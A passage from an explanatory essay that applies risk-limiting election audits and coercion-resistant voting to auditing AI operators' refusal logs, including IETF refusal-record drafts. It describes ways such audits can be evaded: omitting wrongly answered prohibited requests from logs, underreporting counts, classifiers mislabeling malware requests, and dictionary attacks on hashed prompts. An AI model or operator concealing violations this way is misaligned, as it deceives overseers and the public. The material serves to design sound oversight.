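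Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. It chose the US Senate race, in which Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

### How Texas draws its sample

The Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), a set of training slides for county officials, explains the procedure. Each county first makes a ballot manifest, an inventory of its batches and the number of ballots in each. The entry for one batch of mail ballots might read "scanner 1, batch 4, 100 sheets". The manifest gives every ballot a number without anyone writing on the ballots. In the slides' example, a manifest covers ballots 1 to 6,625. Ballot 538 is in the batch from early voting at the library, so workers open that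 container and take out the ballot.

The counties send their manifests to the state, which picks the ballots using a seed, a number that nobody could have predicted. In its announcement, reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026), the state promised a 10-digit seed and a livestream of the selection on November 18. Radcliffe reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice. A program called a pseudo-random number generator then turns the seed into a list of ballot numbers. The same seed always produces the same list, so anyone with the seed, the manifests and the program can confirm that officials did not pick convenient ballots.

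The manifests have to be final before anyone rolls the dice for the random draw. If a county could edit its manifest afterwards, it could renumber the batches so that the draw missed a suspicious one.

Workers then read each selected ballot and enter the voter's choices, and software calculates the remaining risk. If the risk is still above the limit, the state draws more ballots. This matches a ballot-polling audit, which samples paper ballots much as an opinion poll samples voters. Texas had used that method in all its earlier risk-limiting audits, according to Verified Voting's *Texas Audit Laws*. A comparison audit instead checks each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. It usually needs a smaller sample, but many voting systems do not keep records that can be matched to individual ballots.

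Neither the announcement nor the slides state the risk limit. Radcliffe wrote while counties were still examining ballots and gives no sample size or result, but notes that state law requires officials to publish the results within days of finishing. BRAVO, a standard rule for ballot polling, can be used to estimate how much work auditing such a race would take at a risk limit of 5%.

### When the audit can stop

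Suppose the reported result is 56% for Talarico and 44% for Paxton. BRAVO keeps a running score, *T*, which starts at 1. Each ballot for Talarico multiplies *T* by 0.56/0.5 = 1.12, and each ballot for Paxton multiplies it by 0.44/0.5 = 0.88. Ballots for neither leave it unchanged. The audit stops and confirms the result when *T* reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the first ten ballots include six for Talarico and four for Paxton, *T* is 1.12⁶ × 0.88⁴, or about 1.18, well short of 20.

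To see why this limits the risk, suppose the race was really a tie. Each ballot would then be equally likely to multiply *T* by 1.12 or 0.88, which average to 1. *T* would behave like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game, and who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If Paxton had won, the chance would be even lower. Officials can therefore check *T* after every ballot without increasing the risk.

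If the reported result is right, the logarithm of *T* grows by an average of 0.56 ln 1.12 + 0.44 ln 0.88 ≈ 0.0072 per ballot. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 420 ballots on average, allowing for *T* slightly overshooting 20. The number varies widely by chance, with roughly a quarter of such audits finishing within 200 ballots and about one in ten needing more than 800.

Judging from the margin, Texans cast about ten million votes in this race, so 420 ballots is a tiny fraction. The sample size needed depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the number of votes cast. A 51–49 race would need about 15,000 ballots on average, and for a lead of a few dozen votes officials might as well count every ballot.

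Bernhard and colleagues define a risk-limiting audit by two conditions. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit must correct the result with a probability of at least one minus the risk limit, and it must never overturn a correct result. Officials could meet this definition at a 5% risk limit by ordering a full hand count 95% of the time, so sampling is only a way to reduce the work.

Because the definition covers the winner and not the exact totals, an audit could properly confirm Talarico's victory even if the true margin were nine points instead of 12. The definition also requires that someone act when the audit fails. Radcliffe reports that Texas law allows a full hand recount if necessary, but Verified Voting finds nothing in the statute on whether the audit's results are binding. Whether Texas's audit meets the definition may therefore depend on what officials would do if it contradicted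 the count.

### Checking the paper first

Some critics complained that the audit was too small. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called it "worse than useless" and wanted Republicans to demand a full audit of the paper records. The podcaster Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wanted a hand count of the whole race and the publication of every chain-of-custody record. The Republican Party of Potter County had already sued for a statewide hand count of federal races. According to *Despite decisive losses, GOP lawsuit continues to seek hand count* (Rice, 2026), the party claims in its lawsuit, without evidence, that Texas's audits could miss hacking or tampering by AI.

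The complaint about sample size is wrong for a race with a 12-point margin, as the BRAVO calculation shows. It also doesn't matter whether a person or an AI tampered with the counting software, because the audit relies on people reading paper. But Oltmann's demand for custody records relates to a real limitation. Bernhard and colleagues define the "correct" winner as the one that a full hand count of the paper would produce. If someone had replaced the paper, both a random sample and the full hand count that the critics want would confirm the wrong winner.

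Bernhard and colleagues therefore recommend a compliance audit first, to check whether the paper is reliable enough to determine who won. Auditors would examine seals and storage records, and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. In 2017, Bernhard and colleagues found that no US state had adequate laws to protect the paper trail and provide evidence that it was intact. The Texas slides list chain of custody and voter-verifiable paper ballots as requirements for an audit, and show the manifest alongside the poll list of people who voted.

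Texas's paper records have two weak points. A few counties offer curbside voting on machines that leave no paper record, so no audit can sample those votes. Most counties use ballot-marking devices, which print the voter's choices, and a corrupted device could print the wrong ones. Voters often overlook such changes, as they did in the mock polling place, but fraud large enough to change the Senate result would be hard to hide. Overcoming Talarico's lead would have required switching about 595,000 votes, and even if only 1% of those voters had complained, officials would have received nearly 6,000 complaints. A close local race would have much less protection, because far fewer switched votes could change its result.

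### The Ohio ballots that nobody counted

A mistake in Ohio the same month showed why the manifest must not come from the count it is supposed to check. Two days into early voting, officials in Lucas County noticed that a question about library funding appeared on ballots outside the library's district. They had to rebuild part of their election database, as Knutson (2026) explains in *Ohio county explains how 2,500 uncounted ballots flipped closely watched state House race*. Staff used storage devices to save the results from the 2,567 ballots already cast, but never loaded them back in. On November 23, the county certified its results without those ballots.

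The Republican led one state House race by 40 votes, which triggered an automatic recount. While preparing for it, workers found thousands more physical ballots than counted votes. The corrected totals put the Democrat ahead by 312. ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026) reports that the paper ballots had been safely in storage all along.

If the county had run a risk-limiting audit instead, the result could have depended on how workers made the manifest. If they had counted the ballots in storage, the manifest would have included the 2,567, and with a reported lead of 40 votes the audit would almost certainly have become a full hand count and found the right winner. If they had exported the manifest from the election database, those ballots would have been missing from it and the audit could not have sampled them. Workers might then have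 read every ballot on the manifest and still confirmed the wrong winner.

### Treating missing ballots as the worst case

In Ohio, the paper was there but the count was short. Ballots can also be missing when the count includes them. Suppose the manifest lists 100 ballots in a batch and the draw selects the 99th, but the container holds only 98. Workers can't skip the missing ballot, because anyone who removed ballots on purpose would have removed the ones that hurt their candidate.

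Jorge Bañuelos and the statistician Philip Stark proposed treating such a ballot as the worst possible one for the reported winner. In the Texas example, it would count as a vote for Paxton and multiply *T* by 0.88. Auditors can do the same when a manifest is too short. If the poll list shows 6,640 voters but the county's manifest covers only 6,625 ballots, they can add 15 imaginary ballots to the manifest and count any that the draw selects as votes for Paxton. If the gap has an innocent explanation, such as voters who left without casting a ballot, the auditors do some unnecessary work, but the risk stays within the limit.

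How much this matters depends on the margin. The Potter County Republicans cite a preliminary discrepancy of just over 4,000 votes in Harris County, which includes Houston. Even if all of those were missing votes for Paxton, Talarico's lead would shrink by only about a third of a percent. In Lucas County, 2,567 unexplained ballots put a 40-vote lead in doubt before anyone had read them.

### Sampling a log of refusals

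An audit of an AI operator needs a claim that is either true or false, like "Talarico won." "We answered at most 1% of prohibited requests" works better than "Our refusal rate was 2.3%", because an exact rate is almost certain to be slightly off. Here a violation is a request that the policy prohibited but the model answered.

The operator would first commit to the log by publishing its hash and the number of entries. After that, someone would roll dice in public to create the seed for the random sample. Auditors would draw entries, read them and count the violations. If more than 1% of the entries are violations, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries contains none is less than 0.99ⁿ. At *n* = 299 this falls just below 5%, so 299 entries without a violation confirm, at a 5% risk limit, that at most 1% of the log's entries are violations. As with ballots, the required sample size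 is almost the same whether the log contains 100,000 entries or 100 million.

An auditor willing to accept one violation needs 473 entries, and one willing to accept two needs 628. But the auditor has to choose the plan before starting. If the true rate is just over 1%, an auditor who reads 299 entries and continues to 473 after finding one violation has about a 7.6% chance of confirming the claim at one stage or the other, because the operator gets two chances to pass.

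A running score like BRAVO's avoids this problem. Suppose the auditor expects a true rate of about 0.2%. Each entry without a violation multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. The audit confirms the claim when the score reaches 20. With no violations, that takes 373 entries, somewhat more than 299, and each violation adds about 200 more. The auditor can stop or continue at any point without raising the risk.

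An operator can fail the audit even when its claim is true. If it wrongly answers 0.5% of prohibited requests, the claim is true, but a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of containing at least one violation. The operator would need a much lower rate to pass reliably with that plan. At 0.1%, it would pass about three times out of four.

### Missing log entries

Suppose an independent count shows 1,000,000 prohibited requests but the log holds only 995,000. The worst-case rule counts all 5,000 missing requests as violations. The claim allows 10,000 violations, so the logged entries may contain at most 5,000 more, or about 0.503%. Auditors now need to sample 595 entries without finding a violation, instead of 299, because 0.99497⁵⁹⁵ is just below 5%.

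The cost rises quickly as more entries go missing:

| Missing from the log of 1,000,000 requests | Violations still allowed among logged entries | Entries to read if none is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 397 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 595 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 1,188 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,968 |
| More than 10,000 | None | No sample can confirm the claim |

Auditors could instead add 5,000 imaginary entries to the log and count any they draw as violations, as with the imaginary ballots. But a sample of 299 would then have a 78% chance of including at least one and failing. Since the auditors know how many entries are missing, subtracting that number from the allowance at the start is better.

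The same rule should apply to entries that have no readable text because the operator deleted it or, as with some OpenAI customers, never logged it. If such entries made up 2% of the prohibited requests, auditors would have to treat them all as violations, and no sample could confirm a limit of 1%, even if the operator had handled those requests perfectly. To make its claim verifiable, the operator would have to limit the claim to customers whose text it keeps, and keep that text until the audit ended.

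### When the operator supplies the count

Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 prohibited requests and wrongly answers 30,000 of them. It leaves those 30,000 out of the log and tells the auditors that it received 970,000. Every request in the log was correctly refused, so the auditors will find no violations in a sample of 299, and would find none in all 970,000. Even if the hash, the dice rolls and the arithmetic are all correct, the audit will confirm the claim that the violation rate is below 1%, when the true rate is 3%.

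An independent count would show the auditors that 30,000 requests were missing. The claim allows only 10,000 violations, so it would fail before anyone opened a transcript. The count has to come from a record the operator does not control, such as one kept by another company that handles the same requests. The Lucas County recount was possible because workers could compare the computer's total with a pile of paper, whereas an operator's log has no paper record to check it against.

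Even an honestly reported total may not be enough, because someone has to decide which requests were prohibited. Anyone who handles a ballot in the Senate race can see that it belongs to that race, but a request for malware doesn't come with a label, so the operator's own classifiers normally supply one. If they mistake 20,000 malware requests for ordinary programming questions and the model answers them, the log may correctly record all 20,000 as "answered", but auditors who sample only the entries labeled "prohibited" will never see them.

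Auditors could sample the whole log instead, but they would need far more entries. If the service handled a billion requests and one in a thousand was prohibited, they would have to read about 299,000 transcripts to find 299 prohibited ones. If they sampled only the 999 million entries labeled "permitted", they would have to read about 600,000 transcripts, and find no violations, to show that those entries contained no more than 5,000. Test requests can check the labels with less work if the operator doesn't recognize them.

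An outside company that counted encrypted requests would face a similar difficulty. It could count all billion requests but would not know which million were prohibited. Under the worst-case rule, every request missing from the log would count as a prohibited request that the model answered. About 10,000 missing requests, or one in 100,000, would use up the whole allowance, and ordinary network faults might cause that many. The two sides would need to match individual requests and explain nearly every difference, as a bank does with its accounts.

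### When reviewers disagree

A ballot auditor may occasionally have to interpret an unclear mark, but the possible answers are few and printed on the ballot. A reviewer of an AI transcript has to decide whether the policy prohibited the request, and then whether the reply revealed enough to count as an answer. Even with the clearer instructions in Hussain's study, the AI judge and the human reviewer disagreed on about 7% of responses, several times the 1% that the audit is supposed to detect.

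Reviewers' mistakes can undermine the risk limit. If the true violation rate is just over 1% and reviewers miss half of all violations, they will find violations in only about 0.5% of the entries they read. The chance of finding none in a sample of 299 is then 22%, so an audit with a nominal risk limit of 5% has a real one of 22%. The auditors could restore the 5% limit by reading 598 entries, but only if they knew how often the reviewers missed violations.

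False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose an operator makes no mistakes, but reviewers wrongly flag 1% of its refusals. A sample of 299 would then have a 95% chance of containing at least one apparent violation, so the operator would almost always fail.

Auditors could write down their rules before the draw, have two people review each transcript independently, and let a third settle disagreements. They could also report the result twice, once counting every disputed transcript as a violation and once counting none. If the claim passes both ways, the disagreements don't affect the conclusion. If it passes only one way, readers would know that the result depends on how someone interprets the policy. The operator should not settle the disputed transcripts, although it may know best what its policy was meant to cover.

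Auditors of refusals also have no obvious next step when a sample fails to confirm the claim. Election officials can resolve an inconclusive ballot audit by counting all the paper. Reviewing a million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 40 full-time reviewers a year, and the operator might delete the text long before then. AI judges could read everything in days, but the auditors would first need to measure those judges' errors against a sample reviewed by people, who also disagree with one another. An audit of refusals may therefore have to end without confirming the claim or establishing the true rate.

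### Who chooses the 1%

Under the rules of a two-candidate race, the candidate with more votes wins, so the audit has to establish that the winner received more votes than the loser. No similar rule determines how many prohibited requests an operator may answer. Even a limit of 1% allows 10,000 answers per million prohibited requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the smallest sample from 299 to 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% would require 29,956.

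If the operator chooses the limit after seeing its own log, it can choose one it will meet. A regulator or customer could set the limit in advance, but would have to weigh the cost of the audit against the harm each wrong answer might do. That harm varies widely. An operator could meet a 1% limit overall with 9,000 wrong answers about biological weapons and none about anything else.

A separate risk limit for each subject would prevent this, but each subject would need its own sample and its own independent count. The operator would also have more chances to pass by luck. If it made false claims about ten subjects and auditors tested each at a 5% risk limit, the chance that they would confirm at least one false claim could be as high as 40%. Reducing the limit to 0.5% per subject would cap the combined risk at 5%, but auditors would then have to read 528 entries per subject instead of 299,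 even if they found no violations.

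## Civitas: coercion-resistant voting and receipts that expose the user

An auditor who samples an operator's log has to read what users asked, and a user who complains about a missing entry has to show a receipt. Someone the user fears can get hold of either the log entries or the receipt. The problem is stricter in elections, because a voter who can prove how he voted can sell his vote or lose his job over it.

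Suppose a buyer offers Omar $50 to vote no. With an ordinary secret ballot, Omar can take the money and vote yes, so few people would pay him. If he has a receipt that shows his choice, the buyer can wait to see it before paying. An employer can also threaten to fire anyone who doesn't bring a receipt for the employer's preferred candidate. Making receipts optional wouldn't help, because the employer could treat a missing receipt as a vote for the other side. Voters must therefore be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to.

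### Secrecy, receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Ballot secrecy means an election reveals nothing about anyone's vote beyond what can be inferred from the result. Helios keeps Omar's vote secret from outsiders, but he could alter his browser to save the random number *r* and use it to prove his vote to a buyer.

Receipt-freeness, which Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra set out in 1994, requires that a voter be unable to prove how he voted, even if he cooperates with a coercer and breaks the system's rules to produce a proof.

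Omar's vVote receipt shows 3, 1, 2 without revealing which candidates the numbers belong to, but a party could still order 900 supporters of Chen to bring back receipts with a 1 at the top. Because each ballot lists the candidates in its own random order, each of the three candidates would get about 300 of these voters' first preferences, and Chen would lose about 600. Bernhard and colleagues call this forced randomization.

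Coercion resistance, as Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson defined it, also covers this attack, along with orders not to vote and demands that voters surrender their login secrets. It requires that voters be able to appear to obey while voting as they like.

### How Civitas uses fake credentials

Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed giving voters a way to hand over a fake login secret that looks real. Clarkson, Chong and Myers (2008), in *Civitas*, turned the idea into working software for voting from home, where the coercer may be an employer or partner sitting beside the voter. It works as follows:

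1. Several officials, called registration tellers, each generate a secret random number for Omar and publish an encrypted copy of it.
2. Omar collects the numbers and multiplies them together. The product is his credential, which he needs in order to vote.
3. When he votes, his software encrypts the credential and his choice, and sends both to electronic ballot boxes without his name.
4. If his employer demands the credential or insists on watching him vote, Omar swaps one of the numbers for another random one and uses the resulting fake. He votes with the real credential when he is alone.
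5. After voting ends, a second group of officials removes duplicates, then shuffles the votes and the list of valid credentials. They compare the encrypted credentials with a test that shows only whether two of them match. They discard votes whose credentials are not on the list, and decrypt the choices on the rest.

The employer can see the supervised vote in the ballot box but can't trace it through the shuffle to learn that the officials discarded it. The officials publish proofs of each step, so anyone can still check the count.

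When a teller gives Omar a number, Omar also needs proof that it matches the published encrypted copy. An ordinary proof would let the employer check the number too. Civitas uses a designated-verifier proof, which shows that either the number is correct or the prover knows Omar's private key. Omar is convinced because the teller doesn't know the key. The employer can't rely on the proof, because Omar could have used his key to make the same kind of proof for a fake number.

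### The cost of the protection

Comparing credentials takes a lot of computing. In a block of 100 voters who each vote once, the officials make 4,950 comparisons to find duplicates and 10,000 to check votes against the list. Counting five such blocks took four officials five hours on 2008 computers, at about 4 cents per voter on rented machines. Splitting New York City's 2.3 million votes in 2004 into blocks of 100 would have reduced the number of comparisons from about eight trillion for a single block to about 340 million.

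Smaller blocks are less private because Civitas publishes a result for each one. If the employer ordered Omar to vote for Chen and Omar's block shows no votes for Chen, the employer can tell that he disobeyed. The number of discarded votes can also expose voters, since a total of zero means that nobody used a fake credential. The officials can hide the true number by adding invalid votes of their own, but this requires more comparisons.

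Civitas also needs part of registration to be hidden from the coercer. If the employer recorded all the traffic between Omar and the tellers and then used Omar's computer to decrypt it, the employer would learn the real numbers and a fake would no longer work. At least one number must therefore reach Omar over a channel that nobody can tap, from a teller he trusts to keep it secret. Clarkson and colleagues recommend registering in person, perhaps long before the election, and using the same credential several times.

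*TRIP* (2022) argues that fake credentials move the hardest problem from voting to registration without really solving it, and that practical versions often assume every voter has special hardware such as a smart card. Voters must also trust their own computers, tell their real and fake credentials apart, and lie convincingly. Clarkson and colleagues did not test whether people could do this. *VoteXX* (2021) instead allows votes to be nullified after casting, to protect even voters whose coercer has learned all their keys.

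Estonia uses a simpler method, which is to let people vote again. They can vote online as often as they like during the voting period, only the last vote counts, and a paper ballot cancels the online ones. The code that voters can scan to check a ballot proves what that ballot contained, but not that it was their last. Nobody has to manage fake credentials, but a coerced voter needs time alone afterwards to vote again. Clarkson and colleagues point out that in another system with re-voting, a coercer can force a new vote and then watch the voter until the election ends. A Civitas voter can use the real credential before or after the coerced vote.

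### Where verifiability and secrecy conflict

Suppose a coercer can record everything that passes between Omar and the authority. Omar's software computes its messages from his choice and some random numbers. If he hands over those numbers, the coercer can repeat the calculation and see which choice fits. Only one choice can fit, because otherwise observers couldn't verify which one the authority should count. A verifiable election therefore can't be receipt-free unless something stays hidden from the coercer. In a polling place, the voting booth provides that secrecy. For remote voting, Clarkson and colleagues described an untappable channel as the weakest assumption known to be enough, and said researchers had been trying to replace it for at least a decade.

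Observers need a record of who voted to check eligibility, but a coercer who ordered Omar to stay at home could look for his name in it. Basin and colleagues proved that MixVote provides verifiability, dispute resolution and receipt-freeness under suitable assumptions about devices and channels. But its published ballots carry voters' signatures, so anyone can see who voted. Civitas hides who voted and still shows that only votes with valid credentials were counted, provided that votes arrive over anonymous channels.

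In return, Civitas gives up some ability to settle disputes. Omar can detect a wrong number from a dishonest teller but can't prove it to anyone else, because he could have faked the evidence himself. Clarkson and colleagues suggest he could try to register again together with an outside auditor, who could confirm the teller's misconduct.

### Proof that a user may want to show

AI users can normally publish their own conversations, and there are good reasons to let them. Suppose Ruth thinks her husband has put spyware on her phone. She asks an AI system how to find it, and a cybersecurity classifier wrongly blocks the request. Researchers who study such mistakes would want to know about the case, and a signed receipt would show them that she hadn't invented it. She would lose that proof if AI receipts were designed, like election receipts, to prove nothing to other people.

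But Ruth's husband could demand the same receipt. So could an employer whose staff ask about joining a union, or a government that punishes certain questions. Ruth could claim that a screenshot was fake, but she couldn't plausibly say that about a receipt the operator had signed. If receipts were optional, her husband could insist that she turn them on.

Some protections against a dishonest operator would make this worse. If each of Ruth's receipts included a hash of the one before, as Benaloh and Lazarus suggest for voting machines, she couldn't remove the spyware question from her history without leaving a visible gap.

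The closest equivalent of a fake credential is a second account. Ruth could fill it with harmless questions and hand it over when her husband asked. This works only if he can't find out how many accounts she has. Giving each user a single digital key, so that auditors could count people, would remove this protection. The body that issued the keys could perhaps also hand out fake ones that the count ignored, as in Civitas. Re-voting has no equivalent, because a later request doesn't replace an earlier one. Even if Ruth deleted the chat, its entry would remain in an append-only public log.

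### Guessing the prompt behind a hash

Ruth's husband could hash his own guesses and look for matches on the public list, just as anyone can recognize a hashed yes or no. This is called a dictionary attack.

Suppose each entry is a hash of the request and the reply. The husband collects 5,000 ways of asking about spyware, fills in each with the names of 40 spyware apps, and pairs every resulting question with 20 standard refusal messages, which gives him 4 million guesses. A laptop that computes 10 million hashes a second can try them all in 0.4 seconds. If one of the hashes matches the entry whose serial number he saw on Ruth's phone, he knows what she asked.

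Refused requests are especially easy to guess because a classifier may return the same short notice every time. An ordinary answer may contain hundreds of unpredictable words, all of which an attacker would have to guess to match the hash. Even a long request can be easy to guess. If a clinic's app sends a page of fixed instructions followed by one of 1,000 diagnoses, someone who knows the instructions needs only 1,000 guesses for each possible refusal message.

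Suppose Ruth's software adds a random secret value *s* of 128 bits, so the entry becomes H(request, reply, *s*). For each of the 4 million guesses, her husband would have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of *s*, which would take about 10²¹ years at 10 billion hashes a second. But if the operator published *s* beside the entry, her husband could include it in every guess and finish as quickly as before. A developer who left out the optional random number in Guan's receipt format could also expose users to this guessing attack.

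The secret value protects Ruth from people who have only the public list, but not from someone with her phone, because her software must store *s* there if she wants to prove her case later. If she deleted *s*, she would lose her proof, but nobody could link the entry to her words unless the operator had kept a copy.

### Four ways to design the receipts

If the operator leaves Ruth's refusal off its public list, the design of her receipt determines who can learn about the omission and how much her husband can prove.

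| Design | Whom it convinces | How it would work in a dispute | What Ruth's husband could prove with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable receipt | Anyone | Ruth can prove the omission to any court, journalist or regulator | What she asked |
| Receipt for one named auditor | That auditor | The auditor can confirm the omission, but others must take its word | Nothing, though he may still believe it |
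| Deniable receipt | Ruth | She knows about the omission but can't prove it | Nothing, because she could have made it herself |
| Aggregate counts alone | Nobody, for a single request | The totals may disagree, but nobody can show whose request is missing | Usually nothing |

A receipt for one auditor could use the same kind of proof as Civitas. The operator would prove that either it accepted the request or it knows the auditor's private key. The auditor can rely on the receipt because it knows it didn't make the receipt itself, but other people can't rule out that the auditor forged it.

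In practice, Ruth's husband probably wouldn't believe that a respected auditor had forged a question about spyware. The auditor could make forgery more believable by producing fake receipts for anyone who asked. But it would then have to keep a record of the fakes to avoid mistaking one for evidence, and a court could demand that record. Ruth also couldn't take her receipt to anyone else if the auditor sided with the operator or shut down, so she would want separate receipts for several auditors.

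Encrypting an ordinary receipt so that only the auditor could read it would not have the same effect. After decrypting it, the auditor would have proof that could convince anyone, and someone could steal that proof or force the auditor to hand it over.

A deniable receipt would use Ruth's key in place of the auditor's. She could then fake a receipt for any question, so even a genuine one would prove nothing to others. She would be in the same position as Omar with his wrong number. She could repeat the request while an auditor watched, but the operator might treat the second request properly, which would tell the auditor little about the first. Letting Ruth convert a deniable receipt into a transferable one when she wanted to complain wouldn't help, because her husband could force her to convert it.

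With aggregate counts, users' software would send an auditor only totals. If users reported 103 refusals and the operator listed 100, the auditor could not tell whether the operator had left out three or some users had reported refusals that never happened. Totals for small groups can also expose people. If an employer knows that only one employee used the service on Sunday, a count of one cybersecurity refusal that day reveals who got it.

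### ChatGPT logs as evidence in court

Even a deniable receipt would give Ruth little protection if the operator kept an ordinary log of her conversation, because courts can use records without cryptographic proof. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. ChatGPT users' conversations became evidence in the case, although the users were not parties to it.

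Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first denied the news publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" of ChatGPT's output logs. In January 2025, Wang asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang 2025). In May, Wang ordered the company to preserve those chats.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team services and most API customers. It included deleted chats, which the company would normally erase within 30 days. The order did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their text.

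The district judge, Sidney Stein, declined to overturn the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. Under that reasoning, a user's wish to delete a chat can be a reason to preserve it. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it kept some data from April to September for the case.

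The publishers also wanted to examine the chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and later settled for a sample of 20 million. OpenAI had tens of billions, so the sample was at most 0.2% of the total. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam*, Wang found that even chats containing no copied articles were relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defenses. Stein upheld the ruling on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI provided the chats under tight access controls, after a process meant to remove or mask personal information.

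In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) required the two sides to agree on how to de-identify these logs too.

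In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI mischaracterized collections of chats it had already de-identified and made searchable, and that this forced them to accept the sample of 20 million chats. If they are right, they had the same problem as an auditor who has to rely on the operator for an inventory of its log.

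The case also gave outsiders an unusual chance to check an operator's claim, because the publishers had access to the same 20 million chats as OpenAI's expert. In October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in those chats, or about one per 830,000. It added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

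In September, both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial on the main legal question, whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside individuals and groups on November 6, 2026, and had not ruled five days later, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

Publishing a log of hashes could also make de-identified chats easier to trace. If the hashes were computed without a secret value, a lawyer with one of the 20 million chats could hash it and search for the result in the operator's list. A match would give the chat's serial number, and anyone who also had Ruth's receipt could connect the chat to her. Masking a name would change the hash and prevent a match, but de-identification would leave a short question with no personal details unchanged, so its hash would still match.

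Adding *s* would prevent this unless the operator handed over *s* along with the text. It would be safest for the operator to delete its copy of *s* after signing the receipt, but auditors who sampled the log would need *s* to check that the text they read matched the published hash. The operator could keep *s* and the text for a fixed period, such as 60 days, and have auditors finish within it. A court could still extend that period, as Wang did with OpenAI's 30 days.

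## Two internet drafts for refusal records

If operators published a hashed entry for every request, auditors would want every operator to use the same format. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes one for services that generate text, images and other content, and cites Grok's image edits in January as the reason. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a format for a different kind of record, in which an operator attacks its own system for controlling AI agents and signs a report of what the system refused.

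Both are internet drafts, working documents that anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each is one person's proposal, and the IETF has endorsed neither.

### How SCITT registers a statement

Kamimura's format relies on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which became a proposed IETF standard in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, who describe it in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, designed it mainly for statements about software. A company might sign a list of the components in its latest release and send it to a transparency service, which keeps an append-only log. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof of the entry. Certificate Transparency does much the same for website certificates.

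SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it does a different job from a voter's receipt, so "inclusion proof" is a clearer name.

Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarization. A notary can confirm who signed a document without knowing whether it is true, and registering a statement likewise proves only that the issuer made it. An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others. A log of refusals built on SCITT has both limits.

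### What the operator would log

Suppose Tomas asks an image service to undress a colleague in a photo. Under Kamimura's draft, the operator would record the request as follows:

1. Before any safety check begins, the operator creates a record called ATTEMPT. It contains an ID, the time, the name of the AI system, the type of input and a hash of the prompt.
2. The safety checks run, and the system refuses the request, produces an image or breaks down.
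3. The operator creates exactly one outcome record, which repeats the ID of the ATTEMPT. The outcome is DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a finished image or ERROR for a technical failure.
4. The operator signs both records and registers them with a transparency service, which returns an inclusion proof for each.

An ATTEMPT can also name the model and the policy. A DENY can add the type of violation, a confidence score and whether a person was involved in the decision.

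An auditor who receives the two records for Tomas's request can verify the operator's signatures and the inclusion proofs, and check that the IDs match and that the outcome isn't dated earlier than the attempt. If these checks pass, the operator did log a refusal, but it may also have sent Tomas the picture without logging it.

### The completeness rule

Since every registered attempt must have exactly one outcome, the totals must satisfy

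attempts = denials + generations + errors.

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests, refuses 50, answers 940 and fails to process 10. If the operator logs them honestly, the three outcomes add up to the number of requests (50 + 940 + 10 = 1,000).

Now suppose that 20 of the 940 answers were mistakes, because the policy prohibited those requests. If the operator registers all 1,000 attempts but withholds the outcomes of these 20, the log has only 980 outcomes, and an auditor can see which attempts have none. Some attempts may still be awaiting a decision, for example from a human reviewer, so the auditor also needs a deadline for outcomes. The draft only recommends that operators document how long outcomes may take.

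The operator can avoid the mismatch by never registering the 20 attempts either. The log then shows 980 = 50 + 920 + 10, which balances, and the refusal rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%. But if the 50 refused requests were the only other prohibited ones, the operator wrongly answered 20 of 70 prohibited requests, or 29%, and its log shows no wrong answers.

Kamimura acknowledges this gap. Kamimura wrote in version 02 that creating the ATTEMPT before the safety check "prevents" selective logging, but in version 04 dropped that word and claimed only that selective logging becomes detectable among the attempts the operator registered.

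### Deleting records after registration

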